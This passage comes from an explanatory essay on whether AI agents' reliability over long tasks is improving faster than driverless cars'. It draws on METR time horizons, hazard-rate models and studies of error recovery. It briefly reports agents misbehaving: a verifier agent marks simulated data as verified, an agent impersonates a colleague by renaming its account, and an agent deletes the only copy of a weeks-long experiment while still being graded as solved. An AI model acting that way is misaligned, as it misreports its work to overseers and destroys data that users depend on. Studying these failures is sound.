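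A language-model agent can go wrong in a similar way, because its earlier output is part of the situation it faces. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% would not have reached that point until turn 69.

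The researchers then edited the record of a model's earlier answers. When the record had no errors, the largest models were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became, even though the questions stayed the same. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. Making the models larger did not remove the effect.

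Training models to reason at length before answering stopped earlier errors from causing more. Versions of Qwen3 trained this way were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was correct. Deleting earlier answers from the record also helped, but telling a model to check itself did not fully solve the problem. A separate test measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models all date from 2025, and adding up numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work. The researchers regard doing well at it as necessary for long tasks but not sufficient.

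In realistic agent runs, mistakes still come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* used labels that marked each step of a run as correct or incorrect. After a correct step, the next was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% of the time in computer use (here, tasks in a terminal). After a wrong step, those rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. New faults fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, as more mistakes followed from earlier problems.

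Part of that jump may be due to the difficulty of the tasks. An agent given a task that is too hard for it will get many steps wrong, often in a row, whether or not one error causes the next. Wang and colleagues make the same point about observational studies of agents. They give more weight to Sinha's edited records and to an analysis of repeated runs that accounted for differences between models and tasks. In that analysis, after an agent departed from the usual sequence of tool calls, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. So errors seem to make further errors more likely, though probably by less than a factor of 11 or 14.

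### The risk of failure as a task goes on

Steps are an awkward unit, because one agent may send a single command where another sends five. METR's time horizons avoid this problem by measuring a task by how long it takes a human. The philosopher Toby Ord has used METR's data to study the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far.

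The simplest possibility is that this rate never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is its 50% horizon. The formula is the one for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. An agent that has an even chance of completing a day's work has one chance in four of completing two days' work, and in general doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. A long chain of subtasks would produce this pattern if failing any one of them failed the whole. Ord therefore took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

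The formula can also be used to calculate every other horizon from a single measured one. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability divides it by ten. Ord calculated that, at the rate horizons were then growing, each nine would take about two years, which happens to be roughly Karpathy's pace at Tesla.

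People's success rates did not fit the constant-hazard formula. In METR's tests, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would predict about 0.4%. Ord gives that prediction as 6.25% because he halves the success rate each time the task doubles in length, when he should square it. The corrected figure strengthens his contrast between people and the formula. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but he also pointed out that averaging over people of different ability would make success rates fall more slowly than the formula predicts.

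The essay's web version, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds that, whether or not the hazard rate is constant, halving it at every moment of a task doubles the horizon at every success rate, and no other change doubles all the horizons at once. METR had found that the 50% and 80% horizons were growing at almost the same pace. To that extent, agents' chance of failing was falling by about the same factor at every stage of a task.

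Nine months later, Ord abandoned the constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This is the next simplest curve that statisticians use for the survival of patients or machine parts. It adds a second number, the shape *k*:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard rate is constant when *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for the models, while the estimate for people was about 0.37. Ord was persuaded because the estimate for every model was significantly below 1. He did not rely on the fit alone, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better.

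The curves differ only slightly near the 50% horizon but very widely far from it. The table shows what each curve would mean for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Shape typical of agents (*k* = 0.6) | Shape estimated for people (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes | 4 minutes |
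| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | Half a second |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

With a falling hazard rate, an agent will succeed at a two-day job three times as often as a constant rate would suggest, which helps a user who can check the result. But a user who needs 99% reliability is worse off, because at that level the agent can work alone only on tasks that take a person under 40 seconds, even though its headline horizon is 12 hours.

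These 99% figures are extrapolations and may mean little, as the half-second in the last column shows. METR fits its data with a different curve, the log-logistic. Hamilton found that it fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that the 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". He was also puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's estimated shape was like that of the other agents, since its very long 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon should have given it a more human shape. He suspects that there is too little data on any one model.

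METR's horizons therefore can't yet show how far agents are from even two nines on tasks of a given length.

### What repeated runs add

Even the claim that the hazard rate falls during a task may be wrong. METR's data compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on every task, but half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. It will succeed on about 75% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard rate, that would imply 56% on two-hour tasks, but the agent will succeed on 62%. The hazard rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. Ord's 2025 essay mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

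In a November preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that any curve of the kind METR or Hamilton fitted could come from tasks on which the hazard rate rises, as long as tasks of the same length differ enough in difficulty. A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore shows only that the shape within a task is at least 0.6. Collecting more data of the same kind would not show whether the hazard rate rises or falls within a task.

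Running each task more than once can help show whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is constant within a task, an agent is as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as on a single run of a two-hour task of the same kind, because the total risk is the same. If agents succeed on both short runs more often than on the single long one, the hazard rate must rise with task length.

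If an agent failed at a constant rate, the task length at which it had an even chance of succeeding four times out of four would be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. In an analysis of METR's runs that Zhao cites, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.4 on average.

Zhao analysed two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks, and calculated a range of uncertainty for every model. No model's range lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard rate. In the older release, the ranges for all five of the strongest models lay entirely on the side of a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. The results from the newer release were less clear. Zhao could make the same comparison for five of its strongest models, and three of them showed a rising rate. But when Zhao used only the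 tasks that METR had timed people doing, not those with estimated times, none of the ten strongest models showed a rising rate.

These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must not influence one another or share an outside cause of failure, such as a faulty server. The spread of difficulty must be the same among short and long tasks, and METR's curve must have the right form. The calculation also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If long tasks differ from short ones in other ways, an apparently rising rate may only mean that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest. Zhao thinks an experiment would have to run the same task at several lengths to separate the two explanations. The preprint has one author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code.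 The author takes responsibility for having checked the proofs and results.

Ord's claim that the hazard rate falls during a task has therefore lost most of its support. Some evidence suggests that the rate rises, as it would if errors compounded, but it comes from one unconfirmed analysis. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks.

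Zhao reports another team's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, this would have been true of about 60% of the sets. Failures are thus concentrated in particular tasks, and a company that can recognise those tasks in advance could avoid assigning them to its agent.

### Noticing a mistake and recovering

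Wang and colleagues drop the chained-step formula's assumption that every mistake is fatal. In their model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error that hasn't yet ruined it, or permanently failed. On each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing.

If the agent never recovers, about 10% of its runs survive 100 steps, and half have failed by about step 44. If it instead has a 25% chance on each step of cleaning up a contaminated run, about 60% of runs survive 100 steps, and half have failed by about step 150. Its error rate is 3% in both cases. To do equally well without recovery, it would have to cut that rate to under 0.6%. The researchers chose these numbers for illustration, but the example shows why the ability to recover can be worth most of a nine (a tenfold cut in the error rate).

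*Locating Hidden Failures* found that agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time after making a first mistake. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent gave no sign of ever noticing it. Agents that did notice had usually been prompted by an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistakes in only about one run in seven. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct when checked on its own.

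Software agents did much better than terminal agents, mainly because they got more feedback. They overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message revealed what they had missed. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of tasks, because they had less feedback to show whether a repair had worked. Chen and colleagues similarly report in their survey that language models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without an outside check.

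The chained-step formula also underestimates success in the software runs. The runs averaged 28 steps, and a correct step was followed by a wrong one 3.0% of the time. By the formula, only about 43% of runs of that length would have avoided every mistake. That figure is rough because the runs varied in length, but the actual success rate was much higher, at 72%, so evidently many of the mistakes did not cause a run to fail.

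Agents can also ignore feedback they receive. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 68 runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the end, but an agent acted on that evidence in only seven. In one run, an agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances for some gyms were only simulated, but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents or their tools sometimes flagged a problem, but the agents usually changed their next action and kept the underlying false belief.

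Those figures overstate how helpless agents are. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed a problem and fully recovered. In addition, a language model annotated the sample, and the researchers have yet to check how far people would agree with it.

Wang and colleagues also describe a run from a simulated software company in which one bad decision wasted the rest of the task. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting was the correct step after sending a question, but it could not help because the question had gone to the wrong person.

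A second system can supply some of the missing checks. *Locating Hidden Failures* describes Scout, a small model trained to find the first mistake in a run. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software repairs. Large general-purpose models were poor at finding the first mistake, and the best of them located it in fewer than a third of runs. Even without Scout, the agents in this test succeeded far more often than the 19% in the earlier terminal runs, so the low recovery rates may already understate what the newest agents can do. Choosing among several attempts also requires that the rejected ones do no harm, which rules out working on a live database.

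### Voting on every step

Under ideal conditions, frequent checks can almost eliminate compounding. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that attempt the puzzle in the ordinary way usually succeed with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but fail almost every time with more.

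The researchers' system, MAKER, assigned each move to separate agents that saw only what they needed for that move. It asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong has often made a reasoning error too. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, and fairly small models were enough.

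The mathematics explains why a few extra votes achieve so much. If the right move has probability *p* and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If a model is right 99% of the time on each move, requiring its answer to lead by three votes gives it a 34% chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. Driverless-car engineers have no equally easy way to raise reliability from 99% to 99.999999%.

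The method requires someone to define the steps in advance, as the researchers did. The right answer must also be the most likely one. If the right move has only a 40% chance, requiring a four-vote lead reduces that to about 16%, because the wrong move usually wins the vote. The method also needs a vote at each small step. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote on answers that each required many additions, the models improved only slightly.

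Agents' usual tasks don't meet these conditions. In the runs analyzed in *Locating Hidden Failures*, 46% of first mistakes were errors of reasoning or planning. Copies of a model that share a false belief are likely to vote for the same wrong plan, and no list of correct steps exists for a bug that nobody understands yet. MAKER shows that errors needn't compound in work that people can divide into small, well-defined steps, such as checking thousands of forms against a fixed rule, but much of the work that companies want long-running agents to do can't be divided this way.

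### Steering errors and collisions

A driverless car corrects nearly all of its small errors, much as commenters on the ten-nines estimate said human drivers do. If it drifts a few inches towards the kerb, its sensors detect the new position a fraction of a second later and it steers back, so the drift has almost no lasting effect.

A collision is different because no later steering can undo it. In the formula from Ross and colleagues, *u* is small for a drift and very large for a crash. Steering errors don't carry over from one ride to the next. Over many rides, serious crashes behave much like independent failures with a tiny probability, so doubling the distance roughly doubles the risk.

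Driverless cars' errors sometimes compound too. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after misreading the collision. Agents fail in a similar way when they form a false belief early in a run and every later action seems reasonable in light of it. Their errors have more opportunities to compound than a car's, because a run may last for hours and mistakes stay in the agent's files and transcript.

A coding agent with a thorough set of tests is the closest match to a car in its lane, because the tests expose many errors soon after the agent makes them. An agent that reconciles a company's accounts may get no such signal until an auditor reviews the accounts months later. This difference may help explain why Karpathy saw the fastest progress in fields where a computer can check the answer.

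Waymo's cars also recover with human help, because their software can often tell when it is unsure. An agent can stop and ask at even less risk, since nothing is moving while it waits. But it will ask only if it recognizes that something may be wrong, and agents rarely recognize this without an error message.

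## Is the reliability of agents rising faster than that of driverless cars?

The time horizons of software agents have been doubling about every four months, while the distance Tesla's driver-assistance system covers between failures has doubled about every 20 months. By that comparison, agents are improving about five times as fast. Their lead is smaller when measured in nines of reliability, and they may have no lead at all if Karpathy remembers his years at Tesla correctly.

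### METR's comparison of July 2025

Time horizons began as a measure of software work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied them to science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming, using a computer through its screen, and driving. METR mostly reused published scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and estimated how long a person would need for each task.

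In software, science and mathematics, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. Agents that worked through a screen or a web page had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but these were growing about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's system doubled only about once every 20 months. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by about half.

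No benchmark covers the system Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (FSD), so METR instead used data from Tesla FSD Tracker. The website combines surveys with records from two apps to estimate how far the cars go between disengagements, when the driver takes over. METR left out software versions with few miles, gave city and highway driving equal weight, and assumed speeds of 30 miles an hour in the city and 60 on the highway. On those assumptions, a version that averaged 100 miles between disengagements would average 150 minutes between them.

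The last step was to multiply the average time between failures by ln 2, about 0.69, which gives the time that a system failing at a constant rate has a 50% chance of lasting. The version in this example would therefore have a 50% horizon of 104 minutes. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change how fast the horizon grows, so a 20-month doubling time means that the distance drivers went between takeovers doubled every 20 months.

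A takeover is much less serious than a crash, and some drivers take over sooner than others. Drivers also choose where to use the system, and METR acknowledged that they may use it only in conditions they know it can handle. The data would understate the software's progress if drivers tried harder roads as it improved, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the roads where it struggled.

METR was more concerned that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo doesn't publish the data METR needed. It has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret the claim. Even a large lead would not show how fast Waymo's cars were improving. They could have gained reliability faster than Tesla's for years, or they could have started with better equipment and easier streets and improved at the same pace.

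More recent figures for Waymo don't settle the matter, because they count different events from the earlier ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff in California helped stopped cars about six times as often per mile as Google's test cars had a software failure or safety takeover in 2014 and 2015. But a test driver took the wheel to prevent an accident, whereas a remote worker may only be answering a question about a blocked lane.

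The comparison also sets agents' test results against cars' performance on real roads. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real work in the same field, because developers can train a model more easily on tasks that are easy to run and score. It also thinks people may build benchmarks in fields that are about to progress quickly. Both effects favour agents in the comparison. METR could not say whether agents' performance on real work lags behind their benchmark results by a constant factor, which would leave the doubling time unchanged, or improves more slowly.

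Another difference may favour the cars. In the FAQ for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A ten-hour task must be a single piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair reveals another problem. By that standard, a ten-hour drive is more like many short drives. A car can double its horizon by making the same mistakes half as often, but an agent must also handle longer problems that may be harder in other ways.

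### Agents' horizons in 2026

In January 2026, METR released new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. It put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so the January figures are no longer exact.

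The doubling time depends on the starting year. It was 196 days over the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. It also depends on the tasks used. With the old set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower and GPT-5's was 55% higher, which made the growth between them look faster.

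Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% figure as more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. An 80% success rate is still a low standard, since one attempt in five fails.

The two horizons may also have begun to grow at different speeds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released three months before Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes and an 80% horizon of 41 minutes. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was three times as long, but its 80% horizon was only about 70% longer. METR has found very similar trends for the two horizons over the longer run, and comparing two models from different companies can't disprove that finding, especially when the estimates have wide margins of error. If the difference persists, though, the headline 50% horizon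 will exaggerate how quickly agents are becoming dependable.

METR's tasks have since become too easy to measure the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. In early September 2026, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. The trend is therefore well measured only up to early 2026.

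Equal multiples of the horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. It found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily. Lengthening a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

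This makes the early growth less impressive, since much of the increase from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour was in the easy stretch. The leading models had passed it by 2025, so the finding does not weaken the more recent trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### How long one more nine takes

A longer horizon means greater reliability on tasks of any given length. How much greater depends on the shape of the curve that relates success to task length. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on tasks of some length and its developers want 99%. On a Weibull curve of shape *k*, they must multiply the 50% horizon by

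(ln 0.90 / ln 0.99)^(1/*k*) ≈ 10.5^(1/*k*)

If the hazard rate is constant, the shape parameter *k* is 1 and the horizon must grow 10.5 times, which takes 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months at four months per doubling, or nearly six years at Tesla's 20 months. If *k* is 0.6, which is typical of the agents in Hamilton's analysis, the horizon must grow about 50 times. That takes 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each.

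| Trend | Doubling time | One more nine, constant hazard | One more nine, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 16 months |
| Agents since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 24 months |
| Agents since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | 36 months |
| Tesla's driver assistance | About 20 months | 68 months | Not calculated, because METR's driving method assumes a constant rate |

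On these figures, agents gain a nine of reliability about two to seven times as fast as Tesla's system. The lowest ratio comes from combining the slowest agent trend with the shape parameter of 0.6, and the highest from combining the fastest trend with a constant hazard.

Karpathy roughly recalls that each nine took about two years at Tesla, which suggests a smaller difference between cars and agents. That would imply a doubling about every seven months, much faster than in the drivers' data and close to the agents' pace since 2019. It would also match the table's 24 months for agents since 2023 with a shape of 0.6. He did not define the failures he was counting, and he left Tesla in 2022, so the two figures for Tesla may not measure the same thing. Anyone who uses his two years per nine as the record for cars can't also assume that agents are improving five times as fast.

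If the horizon doubles at a steady rate and the curve keeps the same shape, each additional nine of reliability takes about the same time to reach. The exponential trend therefore supports the regular progress Karpathy describes in his march of nines, but not his estimate of a decade. It also doesn't show that each nine takes equal work, because AI companies have been spending much more on training each year.

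That spending is one reason to doubt that the recent pace will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, uses a sizable share of the computing budget. At threefold a year, one more nine of reliability would take just over two years with a constant hazard and about three and a half with a shape of 0.6.

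With a constant hazard, an agent needs a 50% horizon of 69 hours to complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time. With a shape of 0.6, it needs about 1,160 hours, or 29 working weeks. Reaching those horizons from 12 hours would take 2.5 and 6.6 doublings respectively, or about ten months and just over two years at four months per doubling. The disputed shape of the curve therefore changes the wait by more than a factor of two, even for one-hour tasks, which are much shorter than the tasks that companies most want agents to do alone.

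All these numbers extrapolate from success rates of 50% and 80% to rates that METR has not measured. They also assume that the curve keeps its shape as the horizon grows, and a change in shape could alter them substantially. For example, a Weibull curve through the two published horizons for Opus 4.6 has a shape parameter of about 0.5, so one more nine would take about seven doublings. Using METR's log-logistic curve instead makes less difference. With the same slopes of 1 and 0.6, one more nine would take 3.5 and 5.8 doublings respectively.

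METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If one task in a hundred has an error that makes it impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%. When METR revised its task set in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated another 53, generally because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes an agent could exploit.

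Another widely used test, τ-bench, had many more errors. It simulates customer service, and Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Agents were significantly more accurate on the 26, so some of their apparent failures had been mistakes in the test.

### More capable but not much more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability across 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the customer-service tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require browsing the web and working with files. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was.

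They used the results to calculate twelve metrics, which cover whether an agent behaves the same way each time, still works when conditions change, predicts when it is likely to fail, and keeps its mistakes from causing serious harm. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low in every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

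Some parts of reliability did improve. Recent models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better. Most models also handled tool failures well. Yet many did worse when the researchers merely reworded a request, although the latest models were modestly better at handling rewording.

These results are compatible with METR's. An agent that goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time has become more capable, but its consistency on that task has fallen from the maximum to zero. If models keep making impossible tasks possible, their horizons can grow while their consistency stays the same. Several more nines of reliability would eventually raise the consistency score too. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, and one that succeeds 99% of the time scores 0.96. The low scores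 therefore suggest that these agents had not begun to add nines across either set of tasks.

The evidence is narrow despite the twelve metrics, because it comes from two benchmarks, with a single software setup for each. A language model judged whether the agents had broken rules. A company could also make the same models behave more consistently by building checks around them.

Tests on short tasks can also mislead us about which agent will do best on long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The models' average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

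Success rates fell much further for some models than for others as tasks got longer. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest rate on the short tasks, 94.9%, and three other models were within two points of it. On the longest tasks, those three succeeded about 80% of the time, but GLM-4.5 Air succeeded 66.7% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B had similar success rates on the short tasks, 74.7% and 75.8%, but were 20 points apart on the longest, at 54.5% and 34.3%.

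The kind of work also mattered. When Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completed parts of a task, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of that length needs 15 to 25. In some fields, then, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent, which is another reason not to apply METR's software trend to all office work.

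The study excluded the leading proprietary models, and its longest tasks were short by current standards. It stopped runs at 120,000 input tokens, less than a hundredth of what an average attempt in SWE-Marathon used. Its rankings compare success on single attempts, so they show that reliability depends on task length, but they don't show whether a model repeats its successes.

### Failures that repeat

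A company that gives an agent the same job every day needs it to succeed every time. Researchers measure this with pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed. If an agent's chance of success on one run is *p* and the runs are independent, pass^*k* equals *p*^*k*. An agent that is 90% reliable then has about a 4% chance of getting through a 30-day month without a failure. The chance rises to 74% at 99% reliability and 97% at 99.9%.

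Real runs are less independent than that. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, according to earlier results that Khanal and colleagues cite. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, with independent runs, it would have succeeded eight times out of eight only about 2% of the time. It actually did so 25% of the time, which is poor for a customer-service agent but shows that the failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

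METR's data show the same pattern. METR, which normally runs each task six times, found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had an even chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them. GPT-5 is not unusual, since most sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, a finding that Zhao credits to Nguyen and Fithian.

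A company that can predict these failures can restrict an agent's tasks, as Waymo restricted its cars' streets. It could give GPT-5 only the one-third of those tasks that the model always completed and leave the rest to people. GPT-5 would do less of the work, but far more reliably than its average suggests. Choosing tasks this way could add a nine or more of reliability without a better model.

To do this, the company must pick the right office tasks beforehand, which is harder than picking the right streets. Waymo's cars can drive the same street thousands of times, but a bug in a program usually needs fixing only once, so the company has to judge from similar bugs whether an agent can handle it. Monthly invoices and routine software updates are better candidates because they recur in nearly the same form. Even then, the company has to test again when it changes models, since the new one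 may fail on different tasks.

A few successes also prove little. If an agent succeeds six times out of six, a tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that task is above 61%. The tasks that agents always solved in METR's data are therefore good candidates for unattended work, but the data do not show that they are safe for it.

Consistent failure also has a drawback. When an agent fails at random, running it again may fix the problem, as long as the first attempt did no damage. When it fails on the same task every time, more attempts only waste money. If a company runs thousands of copies of the agent, they will all tend to fail on the same kind of case.

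An agent could also help by recognising when it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues divide this ability into calibration and discrimination. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it succeeds about 80% of the time. An agent with good discrimination reports higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its reports don't help anyone choose which results to check.

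Recent models had become better calibrated. Their discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. After each agent finished a task, the researchers asked how confident it was. A low rating can prompt a person to check the result, but by then the agent may already have issued a refund or changed a customer's booking.

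## Can an agent's mistakes be undone?

Unlike a collision, a bad code edit can be reversed in seconds. If people can undo most of an agent's mistakes, they can let it run unattended even if it is less reliable than a driverless car needs to be, so unattended agents should take less time to arrive. How far this holds depends on what the agent does and on what ways to recover from its mistakes people set up before it started.

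### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Researchers in automated planning call an action reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the earlier state, as *POLAR* (2026) explains. Many office actions are only compensable, meaning that a later action can offset the harm but not erase it. If an agent charges a customer by mistake, for example, a refund returns her money, but she may have missed a rent payment while it was gone.

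| Class | Examples | What remains after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An edit to version-controlled code; a change to a database with a recent snapshot | Nothing, if nobody has relied on the change |
| Compensable | A mistaken charge, followed by a refund; a wrong record, followed by a correction | The delay, the cost of the repair and whatever people did in the meantime |
| Irreversible | Disclosed data; a sent message; a deletion without a backup | Most or all of the harm |

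One run in *Locating Hidden Failures* shows how easily an agent can do something irreversible. The agent was building a software project when the disk filled up, so it deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, but the test still graded the run as solved.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) call an action reversible only if there is a backup of the earlier state, whoever restores it can do so without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A public post fails the last condition even if it is deleted, because its readers may remember it. Waghmare and Sufi also classify some actions as hard to recover from, because repair needs a person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort.

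The same action can also belong to different classes in different settings. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and none of the three restored text in a richer editor. The browsers' settings also differed, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. These results suggest that a list of tools isn't enough to establish how far a task can be rolled back, although *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats this as a property of the task's tools that is known before the agent starts.

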